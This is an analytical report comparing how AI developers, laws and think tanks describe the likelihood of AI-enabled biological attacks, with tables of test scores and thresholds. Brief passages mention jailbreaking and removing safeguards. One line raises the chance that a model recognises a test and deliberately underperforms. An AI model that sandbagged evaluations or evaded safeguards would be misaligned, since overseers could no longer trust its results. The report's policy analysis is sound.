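OpenAI's statements about its models' biological capabilities changed over the next year and a half, but none of the conclusions below included a probability of an attack or an estimate of deaths.

| Date | Model | Evidence | Conclusion about biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Future models | Progress so far, with the o3 model still below High | OpenAI expects some to reach High |
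| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Mostly written tests of biology and troubleshooting | Treated as High |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Similar tests | Treated as High |
| August 2025 | gpt-oss, an open-weight model | Similar tests after retraining to increase capability | Below High |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | Similar tests | All treated as High |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Four tests for High and four for Critical | Treated as High, but not as Critical |
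| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Similar tests and new exploratory ones | Meet the High threshold |

The June 2025 warning was a forecast about capability and gave no date or probability. News coverage made it sound more alarming. Fortune (2025) reported that the next models might enable people "with no scientific background" to create dangerous agents, and that OpenAI expected some to reach its "highest risk tier". OpenAI's own definition of the High level, which BGR quotes, concerns novices "with basic relevant training", and High is the lower of the framework's two levels.

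A month later OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and run commands on a computer. OpenAI treated the launch as High, while acknowledging that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model met the definition. It did the same for GPT-5 in August. Anthropic had used similar rule-out reasoning for Claude Opus 4 in May.

OpenAI's description of the threshold also shifted. In the GPT-5 statement, which the document tracker ConductAtlas reproduces, OpenAI described its "defined threshold" as helping a novice "to create severe biological harm". The framework's threshold is helping a novice create a known *threat*. Someone who makes a dangerous substance has created a threat, but has caused severe harm only if thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or the economic damage is enormous. The later wording therefore makes High sound closer to a catastrophe than it is.

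By July 2026, OpenAI was applying the precaution to a whole model family. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models as High, including Luna, the fastest and cheapest. Because the label covers both the cheapest model and the most powerful, it can't show how much the risk has grown since ChatGPT agent. OpenAI also notes in the card that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps, but does not estimate the probability that all of them succeed.

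### The worst case for an open-weight model

OpenAI faced a harder decision with gpt-oss in August 2025, because anyone can download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and train it further. To estimate what the model could do after such changes, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, trained it with access to web browsing to be as capable as possible on tasks related to biological threats, and then tested it.

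"Worst case" here means the greatest capability a determined user could get from the model. In everyday use, the worst case of a biological attack would be the one that kills the most people. The paper does not estimate deaths or how likely anyone is to retrain the model for an attack, so in Kaplan and Garrick's terms it estimates the hazard.

The researchers found that the retrained model performed worse than OpenAI's o3, which was below High, so they had reason to think that gpt-oss was below High even after hostile training. They also compared it with other open-weight models and found that it might slightly increase the biological capabilities available from such models, without substantially advancing them. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

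The comparison with o3 is the stronger argument because it tests gpt-oss against a fixed standard. But the retrained model shows only what OpenAI's researchers could achieve in 2025. Someone may later find a better training method, and OpenAI can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. The comparison with other open-weight models is an argument about marginal risk, which becomes easier to make as competitors release stronger models.

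### Four tests and a precaution for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows in more detail how the company uses scores to assign a label. OpenAI thinks that one of the main obstacles for novices is a lack of practical laboratory skill, including the ability to work out why an experiment failed, so its four tests for the High level consist of questions about practical laboratory problems.

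| Test | Questions | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, some with images | 322 | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures | 108 | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | 60 | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Errors in unpublished procedures | 156 | 36% | 48% | 63% |

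OpenAI counts three of the four results as above the threshold, but only two would be if it didn't score refusals as correct. Astra declines to answer some questions that could be dangerous, and OpenAI counts those refusals as correct answers to get an upper bound on what the model knows. On the 60-question test, this adds 16 correct answers and lifts Astra from well below the threshold to well above it. This is a sensible precaution, since a user who got around the refusals might receive correct answers, but it doesn't show that the model knows those answers.

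The thresholds are uncertain too. Three of them are roughly the 80th percentile scores among groups of 36, 19 and 12 experts. In the group of 12, the threshold is close to the third-best score, so replacing one or two participants could change it noticeably. OpenAI is also considering retiring two of the tests that Astra passed, because their scores may no longer distinguish between models.

OpenAI concluded from these results that Astra should be "precautionarily treated as High", and added that further laboratory studies might change that conclusion. But in the summary at the start of the same assessment, OpenAI wrote that it had "determined" that Astra reaches the High level. The summary thus credits Astra with a capability that, according to the more cautious passage, it may not have. A reader who saw only the summary would think that OpenAI had stronger evidence than it did.

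Another limitation is that the tests compare Astra with experts, whereas the High threshold concerns help to novices. A model that can spot an error in a written procedure may still be unable to guide a beginner through the work. The best evidence on whether it can comes from studies that observe novices in a laboratory with and without a model.

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities, and by early September it had concluded that Astra had them. Under supervision, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and an operating system and built working attacks on both. An equivalent test in biology would be unethical, so OpenAI may stay at "cannot rule out" there for much longer.

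### Why Astra was not treated as Critical

For the Critical level in biology, OpenAI used four tests in which the model predicts the results of experiments on proteins and viruses. Astra scored below the indicative threshold on all four. It came closest on a test of how protein changes affect a virus used in gene therapy research, scoring 0.53 against a threshold of 0.60. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on that test was almost identical. OpenAI concluded that Astra "does not need to be treated as Critical".

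OpenAI again reports the difficulty it described in 2024, writing that setting a threshold "is difficult" for three of the four tests. It settled on preliminary values after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. Those experts helped choose a test score that would cause concern, which is a different judgement from how likely a model with that score is to contribute to a catastrophe.

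OpenAI has a reasonable argument for treating low scores as reassuring. At least one of the tasks is more constrained than designing something new, so a model that does badly on it will probably struggle with the harder problem. This argument works only if the thresholds are low enough. It also covers only part of the definition of Critical, because a model can meet that definition by completing the whole process without human intervention, and none of the four tests measures that.

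The two levels also place the burden of proof differently. OpenAI treated Astra as High despite incomplete evidence, but it did not treat incomplete evidence as a reason to call the model Critical in biology. This may be partly because a High rating calls for safeguards that OpenAI already has, while a Critical rating would require it to stop development until it had specified new ones.

### Firmer wording for GPT-6.2

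OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes its main finding that both models "meet" the High threshold for biological and chemical capabilities. The quoted text no longer includes the word "precautionarily".

The test scores don't explain the firmer wording. According to Mowshowitz, results fell slightly on the High tests and improved a little on the Critical tests. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), from the nonprofit SecureBio, found "mixed changes" compared with earlier models and no distinct step change in biology. A reader who compared only OpenAI's labels might think the evidence had become stronger between September and November.

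OpenAI also tried some new kinds of test, and Turner (2026) quotes the descriptions at length in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*. One test addresses the route to Critical that the four earlier tests left out. The research company Sequitur gave GPT-6.2 Astra a simulated laboratory and several weeks' work on harmless organisms, then measured how much the model could do without help. OpenAI says it does "not yet have an indicative threshold" for a worrying result.

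In another test, the model estimates the probability that an experiment will support a given hypothesis. OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results from seven academics, so it can compare the model's probabilities with what happened. OpenAI has no such record of AI-assisted attacks to calibrate its own judgements of risk against.

OpenAI relied on expert opinion for the question closest to the Critical threshold. Two specialists in pandemic science used simple, open-ended requests to try to elicit ideas for new threats from a version of the model without biological safeguards. They judged that the model "shows weakness" at this and struggles to combine known concepts creatively. OpenAI withheld the details because they could themselves be dangerous. The exercise imitated an attacker without specialised knowledge, so it is weaker evidence about whether the model meets the Critical definition,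 which concerns help to an expert.

Mowshowitz doubts that the GPT-6.2 models deserve the Critical label in biology, but is "not so confident that they don't". One reason is that a model may recognise a test and deliberately do badly. OpenAI found more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. If this awareness affected the biology results, a score below the threshold would be less reassuring.

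## Other developers' frameworks and the laws that ask for risk estimates

Most other developers also set their biological thresholds by what a model could help someone do. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that the published thresholds are mostly slight variations on the question of whether a model significantly enables people with "limited scientific expertise" to obtain, produce or use biological threats. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with published frameworks. These frameworks differ mainly in what they add about likelihood and severity.

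### Expected harm without a number

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) comes closest to the language of risk analysis. A model reaches the framework's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it gives people with low to medium resources uplift "resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale". Google measures the additional harm against a world without generative AI.

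Expected harm is at the top of the six-step scale, but Google gives no number for it and doesn't define "severe". A reader learns only that the model makes things worse than they would be without AI. This is a relative change of unstated size, so it belongs on step 4.

The wording also has two possible meanings. If "severe" meant 1,000 deaths, the threshold could require a model to add 1,000 expected deaths a year, or only to add some risk of an attack that would kill 1,000 people. A model that raised the annual chance of such an attack by one in 10,000 would add 0.1 expected deaths a year. That would meet the threshold on the second reading, but the first requires 10,000 times as many expected deaths.

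In April 2026 Google added a lower level for models that create a material risk of attacks causing "significant but not severe harm". Google gave no boundary between "significant" and "severe", so outsiders can't tell which level covers an attack that kills 200 people.

Like OpenAI, Google considers likelihood after it assesses capabilities. It treats the risk from a model that reaches neither level as acceptable. If a model reaches one, Google may release it only after judging that safeguards have reduced "the increase in likelihood of harm" to "an acceptable level". It can take into account how well the safeguards work, how many people will have access, whether other public models are equally capable and how often people have attempted such misuse. These are most of the inputs to an estimate of marginal risk, but Google doesn't specify what level would be acceptable. The commentary *Google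 DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the new lower level and criticizes Google's continued reliance on internal judgement.

Google does see some use for numerical estimates. In the *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, Google DeepMind explains that it chose its scenarios using published research, case studies, expert surveys and its own experts' judgement. It calls estimates of expected harm "highly uncertain given the lack of historical and empirical data", but considers them worth attempting because a rough magnitude helps it decide which scenarios matter most. Estimates can be less accurate for setting priorities than for approving a release. An error that inflates two estimates tenfold doesn't change which scenario ranks higher, but it could make an acceptable risk look unacceptable.

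### How much a model must contribute

Under its *Frontier AI Framework*, Meta assessed whether a model would "uniquely enable" one of its threat scenarios, which describe how someone might bring about a catastrophe. In April 2026, Meta replaced that framework with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, under which it mainly assesses whether a model could "substantially contribute" to a scenario. Meta defines a substantial contribution as "a material factor" in the outcome, whereas a model that uniquely enables an outcome is "an essential controlling factor".

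Meta's new test is whether a model could substantially contribute to an attack, which is easier to meet than the old test of whether it would uniquely enable one. If three companies offered models that gave an attacker the same substantial help, none would meet the old test, because the attacker could use either of the others, but all three could meet the new one.

The revision also relaxed the consequences. Previously, the instruction for a model at the High level was "do not release", and Meta was to stop developing a model at the Critical level. Meta can now proceed in both cases if safeguards reduce the risk to "moderate or lower". The revision probably brings more models under scrutiny but makes Meta less likely to abandon any of them.

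Meta lists three chemical and biological outcomes. People with low or moderate skill might acquire known "medium-impact" weapons, skilled groups might acquire known "high-impact" ones, and skilled groups might develop high-impact biological weapons with new properties. Meta gives no number of deaths for either level of impact. It also requires outcomes to be "plausible", and uses the word in the same weak sense as OpenAI does.

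Meta now uses "uniquely enable" in only one part of its Critical level, for scenarios whose risk it cannot mitigate. These include new catastrophic risks "whose likelihood or severity we cannot adequately characterize or bound". In this narrow case, being unable to estimate a risk counts against the model. The developer Cohere does nearly the opposite, as it leaves out radiological and nuclear risks partly because research on their likelihood is immature, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Both companies lack good estimates, but Meta's approach is safer if the unknown risk turns out to be large.

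### Casualty figures and test limits

xAI, which develops the Grok models, published more numbers than Google or Meta and then removed them. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), from August of that year, included a minimum death toll. In December the company issued xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) to comply with California's law on frontier AI, and adopted the law's definition of catastrophic risk. It issued a new version, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in June.

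| Version | Harm it focuses on | Likelihood | Limit on answering restricted biology and chemistry queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | More than 100 deaths, or over $1 billion in damage | "Foreseeable and non-trivial" | Fewer than 1 in 20 |
| December 2025 | Death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage | "Foreseeable and material" | Fewer than 1 in 20 |
| June 2026 | No figure | No figure | No figure |

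The two 2025 versions set a numerical minimum for severity but described likelihood in words. The term "non-trivial" excludes only risks too small to bother with, and people disagree about how small that is.

To qualify for release, Grok had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries on an internal test that xAI had developed with SecureBio. A reader could easily mistake this limit for a 5% risk of catastrophe. If Grok performed the same way in everyday use, it would answer fewer than 50 such queries a year if people with harmful aims sent 1,000, and fewer than one on average if they sent ten. Neither number measures how many answers would contribute to an attack. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) adds that xAI did not tie the limit to any particular threat scenario.

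Meta's new framework has limits of the same type. As an illustration, Meta would require a model to refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on a test about biological weapons, and at least 40% of the time when testers use common techniques to get around refusals. Up to 20% of answers could therefore be unsafe even without those techniques, compared with xAI's former limit of 5%. But the companies use different questions, so the figures don't show that Meta accepts four times as much risk.

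xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026) shows how much the choice of questions matters. The outside evaluator LatchBio gave Grok 4.6 a set of 46 tasks that look like ordinary research but conceal a hazard. Grok refused 59.2% of them and completed 64.8% of a separate set of routine tasks. No other model tested exceeded 50% on both. A developer could meet a strict limit on openly dangerous questions with a model that still helps with many disguised ones.

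xAI had earlier considered limits on test scores. xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025) gave 15% as a possible limit on a virology test on which expert virologists averaged 22.1%. The company dropped these limits from the August version. GPT-6 Astra now scores far above the experts' average on that test, so a limit set below their level would have become a serious constraint.

### Scores, ratings and coloured zones

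A few developers describe likelihood more directly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reports that the chipmaker Nvidia calculates risk as "likelihood x severity x observability", and that Cohere rates both the likelihood and the severity of harms from "low" to "very high". Cohere's separate ratings avoid the ambiguity of Anthropic's single word, though "low" is still undefined.

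Nvidia's formula multiplies scores, so its result is not a number of deaths, although it resembles a calculation of expected harm. It also doesn't seem to be connected to specific scenarios, so it can't show how likely a biological attack is. In an earlier edition of its survey, *Common Elements* (2025), METR observed that both companies emphasize the risks of particular fields of use, not only catastrophes. Perhaps that makes likelihood easier to rate, since there are records of ordinary failures.

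Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, sorts models into three zones. Green-zone models are suitable for routine release, yellow-zone models need stronger safeguards and controlled release, and red-zone models require developers to suspend development, release or both. Red lines mark outcomes the laboratory considers intolerable, and yellow lines are early warnings based on concrete threat scenarios. The laboratory builds these scenarios from where people use a model, who poses the threat and what the model can do.

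In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Shanghai AI Lab (2025) applied the zones to 18 models from Chinese, American and European developers. The biological tests measured how well models found errors in laboratory procedures, what they knew about hazardous biology and whether they refused harmful requests. No model crossed a red line, but the lab was "unable to rule out" that most were in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks. It wrote that any stronger claim would need detailed threat modelling.

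The laboratory used the same rule-out reasoning that Anthropic and OpenAI used at about the same time. Because it judged many developers' models against the same lines, a reader can compare the models without first working out how OpenAI's High relates to Anthropic's CB-1. But the zones don't measure how much more likely a catastrophe becomes when a model moves from green to yellow.

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025), which shares its title with an OpenAI document, tracks capabilities that "could emerge over the short-to-medium term" and threaten national security or public safety. The table shows where the wording of this and the other documents falls on the six-step scale.

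| Developer and date | Wording | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | "additional expected harm at severe scale" | 4, relative change |
| Cohere, 2025 | Likelihood from "low" to "very high" | 3, verbal rating |
| xAI, December 2025 | "foreseeable and material risk" | 3, verbal rating |
| Meta, April 2026 | "substantially contribute to any threat scenario" | 2, capability claim |
| xAI, June 2026 | "could lower the barrier to entry" | 1, possibility claim |
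| Shanghai AI Lab, July 2025 | "unable to rule out" the yellow zone | 1, possibility claim |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | "could emerge" | 1, possibility claim |

None of these developers gives an absolute probability of a biological attack in the wording above. A higher step doesn't make a framework more useful. Meta's capability claim is easier to check than Google's reference to expected harm, because testers can measure what a model contributes to a task.

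### How the frameworks scored on risk tolerance

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* contains the most detailed comparison of the frameworks. Researchers at SaferAI scored twelve companies from 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria, which they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher made the first assessment in three of the four areas, another did so in the fourth, and two more reviewed the results. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

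One criterion concerns risk tolerance, the most risk a company is willing to accept. To score well, a company must state this limit as a combination of probability and severity. No company did, and the highest score was 10%. OpenAI and Magic received it for partly defining severe harm in numbers, and Meta for expressing a hope that its work would encourage "the quantification of risks and benefits".

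Companies scored higher when they could describe their risk tolerance in words. Meta scored 75% for describing the outcomes it wants to prevent, and xAI scored 50% for its figures of 100 deaths and $1 billion. Google DeepMind scored 10% because it referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the terms. The researchers also found that no company documents a process for setting its tolerance, so a company that published a number might still be unable to show why it chose that number.

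The study is limited evidence about whether developers estimate probabilities. The researchers read only the frameworks and excluded system cards and other publications, where an estimate for a particular model would more naturally appear. They also scored whether a commitment exists, not whether it is any good, so a company could have scored well by announcing that it would tolerate one catastrophe a year. Low scores therefore show that companies haven't publicly committed to a numerical limit, but companies may still calculate probabilities privately.

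Since the study, developers have removed some of the material that earned them credit. xAI's latest framework no longer includes the death and damage figures, and Meta now hopes to encourage research into "the science of frontier risk management" instead of research into quantifying risks. Google's framework now has more detail about how the company decides to accept a risk, but still no number.

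### What the EU Code asks for

The safety and security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires signatories to estimate the probability and severity of harm for each "systemic risk", meaning a potential for large-scale harm. One of the risks they must consider is that a model helps someone make or use a biological weapon. Companies can sign the Code to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act, which places extra duties on those whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk.

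The chapter allows these estimates to be quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative. Its examples include ranges of percentages and euros, a score such as "moderate", and a pairing such as an "unlikely" event with "high" impact. A verbal rating like Anthropic's "very low" would therefore be an acceptable format, although readers would learn more from a rating that pairs likelihood with impact.

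Another part of the chapter, Measure 4.1, covers which risks a company may accept. As the Future of Life Institute summarizes it, signatories must set "clear and measurable thresholds", justify them and leave a margin for error. A company can meet the "measurable" condition with a threshold based on what a model can do, such as a test score, even if nobody knows how that score relates to the probability of an attack.

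The institute compared eight companies' practices with this measure in November 2025. It found no public framework from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. Of the other five, only xAI had a numerical threshold for biology, the 1 in 20 limit that it later removed.

xAI wrote its 2026 framework with the Code in mind and repeats the requirement almost word for word. The company says that it estimates "the probability and severity of harm" with state-of-the-art methods, considers both when it reviews the risk remaining after safeguards, and adds a safety margin. It publishes no estimate, not even a verbal rating. Compared with the 2025 versions, readers learn more about the procedure and less about the limits it is supposed to enforce.

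### Catastrophic risk in California and New York

California's SB 53 sets a numerical standard for severity but not for likelihood. Its definition of catastrophic risk, which xAI quotes in full, requires a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The model must contribute in one of three ways, one of which is providing "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

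The casualty figure is low enough to include attacks far smaller than a pandemic. The law sets no numerical threshold for "foreseeable" or "material", so two developers could agree that an attack has a one in 100,000 chance each year but disagree about whether it is a catastrophic risk.

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, used the term "critical harm" for death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. It would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of such harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after she and the legislature agreed on amendments to bring it closer to California's law. Like SB 53, the act does not require developers to publish a numerical probability.

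SB 53 may even discourage precise promises. Large developers must publish a framework, and the state can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it, though the SaferAI researchers point out that what counts as a violation is unclear. If a company promised to keep the annual probability of an attack below 0.01%, a critic could challenge its calculation, whereas a promise to keep the risk "acceptable" is much harder to break. This could help explain why xAI dropped its test limit six months after the law took effect, but its new framework gives no reason for the change.

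xAI's December 2025 framework shows how little a company needs to disclose about likelihood under the Californian law. In a document written specifically to comply with it, xAI describes the steps involved in making a biological weapon, lists the safeguards and sets the 1 in 20 limit, without giving a probability for any step or for an attack. The nearest it comes to a conclusion about likelihood is for nuclear and radiological weapons. There xAI writes that its models do not "substantially increase the likelihood" of misuse and pose "an acceptable risk".

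### Anthropic's proposal for a federal law

Anthropic wants governments to require more than SB 53 does. Its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June 2026, proposes duties for developers that train very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. It recommends a definition of catastrophic risk in line with California's.

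Under the proposal, these developers would publish a risk report at least every six months that assesses, among other things, the risk remaining after safeguards. A member of the public should be able to "reach a similar overall conclusion about the level of risk" as someone with all the company's information. This standard is demanding, but without numbers it's hard to know whether a developer has met it, because an outsider and an employee could mean different things by "low".

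Developers would also have to hire an independent evaluator, who could question them about the likelihood of a catastrophe and would publish any disagreement with their overall assessment. The proposal doesn't require the developer or the evaluator to state a probability, but the evaluator could include one, since Anthropic would restrict publication mainly to protect confidential information.

The choice of words could affect whether a government agency can act. In one of Anthropic's options for enforcement, the agency could seek fines or block new releases if the developer or the evaluator found "a significant risk of catastrophic harm". To prevent overreach, Anthropic suggests that lawmakers could stop the agency from acting on its own assessment. But Anthropic doesn't define "significant". An evaluator who put the annual chance of a catastrophe at one in 1,000 could call that risk significant,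 which would allow the agency to act, or "low but not negligible", which probably would not.

Anthropic recognizes that companies might look for lenient evaluators and suggests that agencies could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. This would make favouritism harder, but two honest evaluators with the same estimate could still reach different verdicts, because the law would still not define how large a risk has to be before it is significant.

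## Think-tank reports and government assessments

None of six prominent reports on AI and biological weapons includes a numerical probability of an attack in its summary, although researchers outside the AI companies can publish one without exposing an employer to a fine. The reports come from established institutions and research groups, including both sceptics and advocates of urgent action. They are only a selection, so they can't show how common each kind of claim is.

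RAND, a nonprofit research institute, published two of these reports. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) tested whether chatbots help people plan an attack. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argued that safety tests underestimate the danger. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the evidence and found it weak.

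The other three are policy reports. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, published *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* in August 2025. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) summarizes a meeting of more than 50 experts. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, published *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology*.

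| Report | Main claim | Evidence | Death toll | Likelihood of an attack | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | Chatbots of 2023 did not improve attack plans | Trial with 12 teams | 0.25 on average in past attacks | Chatbots don't "substantially increase" planning risks | Larger trials |
| Peppin and colleagues | Current models pose no immediate risk | Review of published studies | None | "may remain low" | Study every stage of an attack |
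| CSIS | AI is lowering the barriers to bioterrorism | Developers' tests, progress in design tools | 27 million, from COVID-19 | "might" | Government testing, better screening of DNA orders |
| Brent and McKelvey | Models can already guide motivated users | A historical case, conversations with three models | None in the summary | "increased probability" | Better tests of models |
| Federation of American Scientists | Testing lags behind AI progress | Expert discussion | 9 million, from COVID-19 | Many pathways are "speculative" | Several layers of defence |
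| Belfer Center | AI reduces the expertise, time and cost an attack requires | Review of the technology | None in the introduction | "closer than policymakers assume" | Mandatory screening, outside audits, faster outbreak detection |

### What RAND's 2024 trial could detect

Mouton and colleagues asked teams of three to play malicious groups, such as a doomsday cult, and write plans for a biological attack. Twelve teams worked on four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet and two teams also had a chatbot. Every team had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours. Eight experts in biology and security then scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless).

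Plans written with a chatbot averaged 3.30 points and those written without one averaged 3.52, a difference that chance could easily have produced. No plan was good enough to support an effective attack. The researchers concluded that the models available in summer 2023 were not capable of planning one.

Twelve teams are too few to rule out a modest effect. Based on the published statistics, the true effect could be anything from a loss of about 1.2 points to a gain of about 0.8. One of the two chatbots also refused many questions, so its results partly reflect its safeguards, and an unrestricted model might have helped more.

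The make-up of a team seemed to matter more than access to a chatbot. Two extra teams with little knowledge of biology or chatbots came last and third from last, although both had a chatbot. Another extra team, skilled at getting around safeguards, wrote the highest-scoring plan. It seems to have done well mainly because its members read scientific papers carefully, and its plan did not go through the group discussion that had lowered the other teams' scores.

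The researchers also looked at past attacks in the Global Terrorism Database, which lists 36 biological attacks among 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years. That is 0.017%, though the RAND report misprints it as 0.0001%. The 36 attacks killed an average of 0.25 people each, or about nine in all.

These figures are reassuring about the kind of attack that has happened before, but they are much weaker evidence about a rare catastrophe. If a catastrophe had a 1% chance of happening each year, the chance of 50 years passing without one would be about 60%. At 6% a year, it would still be about one in 20. The historical record therefore can't distinguish an annual probability of 1% from one in a million, although the first implies 10,000 times as many expected deaths.

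### An "increased probability" of unknown size

Brent and McKelvey challenge the assumption, made in many reassuring assessments, that making a biological weapon takes tacit knowledge. Tacit knowledge is skill that people gain through practice and can't easily put into words. If the assumption is right, someone who learns the theory from a chatbot will still fail in the laboratory.

In RAND's "Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk," Roger Brent and T. Greg McKelvey Jr. first cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who made explosives in 2011 without scientific training, relying heavily on information from the internet. They also questioned three AI models from 2024 and judged that all three gave accurate guidance on a demanding virology procedure.

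The title of the RAND paper states without qualification that current models increase the risk of biological weapons. RAND's summary is more guarded, warning that flawed safety assessments "may create a false sense of security, leading to an increased probability" that someone will use such weapons. Here the increase comes from complacency about AI and is stated only as a possibility.

The summary doesn't give the size of the increase. Neither does the abstract of the June 2025 preprint, Brent and McKelvey's *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*, nor *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a University of Virginia author's detailed account of the argument. Like "materially" in Anthropic's risk report, "increased probability" can describe a rise of any size.

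The Norwegian case shows that an untrained person can complete a difficult technical project, but not how often such people succeed. The case study would be the same whether one in two attempts succeeded or one in a thousand. The project was also chemical rather than biological, though according to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity*, Brent and McKelvey reply that it was more complex than ordinary laboratory work with animal viruses. But the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo failed with biological weapons in the 1990s, despite having trained scientists and, according to CSIS, a budget in the millions of dollars.

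More recent trials give each side some support. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes a randomized study of 153 people doing real laboratory work. Models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete the tasks, though the novices made modest gains on intermediate steps. In another study, novices doing computer-based tasks were 4.16 times as accurate with AI as with the internet alone. These results suggest that AI helps much more with information and analysis than with physical work, so practical skill may still be a barrier.

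Such trials also go out of date quickly. A participant in the Federation of American Scientists' meeting pointed out that the research shaping policy in 2025 dated from 2024 and used models created in 2022. Newer models can usually do what older ones did, so a finding that a model helps tends to stay true. A finding that a model doesn't help may stop being true with the next release.

### One passage, word by word

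CSIS distinguishes chatbots from biological design tools, which are AI systems trained on biological data to predict or generate proteins and genetic sequences. Someone reading a passage about these tools can easily go from considering what AI might do to thinking that a catastrophe is likely.

CSIS reasons that if current tools can produce useful designs, more capable tools "presumably" "could" produce harmful designs. Using bird flu as an example, it suggests that malicious actors "might" use a more advanced tool to create a version that is both highly lethal and highly contagious. Such a virus "would likely" make COVID-19, which CSIS says has killed more than 27 million people, "look like the common cold".

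| Wording | What it describes | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| "presumably", "could" | What future tools will be able to design | Possibility claim |
| "might" | Whether someone will use a tool to create the virus | Possibility claim |
| "would likely" | How bad the result would be if that happened | Conditional probability, in words |
| "more than 27 million" | Deaths from COVID-19 | Historical estimate for a different event |

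"Likely" is the strongest of these words, and it applies only to severity. A reader who remembers "likely" and "27 million" could easily conclude that CSIS expects such a pandemic. But the CSIS passage is compatible with either a one-in-ten or a one-in-100,000 chance that someone creates the virus in the next ten years. If "likely" means 70%, the chance of a pandemic worse than COVID-19 by this route is 7% in the first case and 0.0007% in the second.

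CSIS goes straight from the creation of the virus to a global pandemic, assuming without saying so that the virus gets out and keeps spreading. But a group could create a virus and never release it, or police could find it first. Quarantine or vaccines could also end an outbreak early. Each possibility makes the catastrophe less likely, regardless of what the design tool can do.

A second gap lies between a design on a computer and a living virus. CSIS explains elsewhere in the report that an attacker would still need physical DNA and would face many complex steps. It also states, directly after the bird flu passage, that today's tools cannot design such pathogens from scratch. Someone who sees the passage quoted alone will miss these qualifications.

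CSIS rates the probability of one step, writing that the chance of users again getting around the safeguards of one openly available design tool "seems relatively high" because users of an earlier version did so within weeks. Legitimate researchers also remove safeguards, so this judgement can't be used as the probability of an attack.

CSIS also states developers' claims more firmly than the developers did. In April 2025, OpenAI expected its models to reach the High capability level "in the near future". CSIS cites this as evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic now flag "substantial and immediate biorisks", and refers to the High level as "high risks". But OpenAI's forecast was about future models, and High is a capability level, not a risk rating.

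CSIS highlights an Anthropic employee who scored 91% in a planning trial with the help of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, above Anthropic's 80% threshold for a substantial increase in risk. CSIS adds that the average score was below the threshold. The average is more informative because the best score in a group partly reflects the ability of the person who achieved it.

### Death tolls from a different event

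Like CSIS, a background paper for the Federation of American Scientists' meeting and Anthropic's risk report both use COVID-19 as a measure of severity. The background paper gives a death toll of at least 9 million, and the risk report uses 7 to 13 million. The estimates differ by a factor of almost four, probably because they treat unrecorded deaths differently. The uncertainty about likelihood is much larger and could easily span a factor of a thousand.

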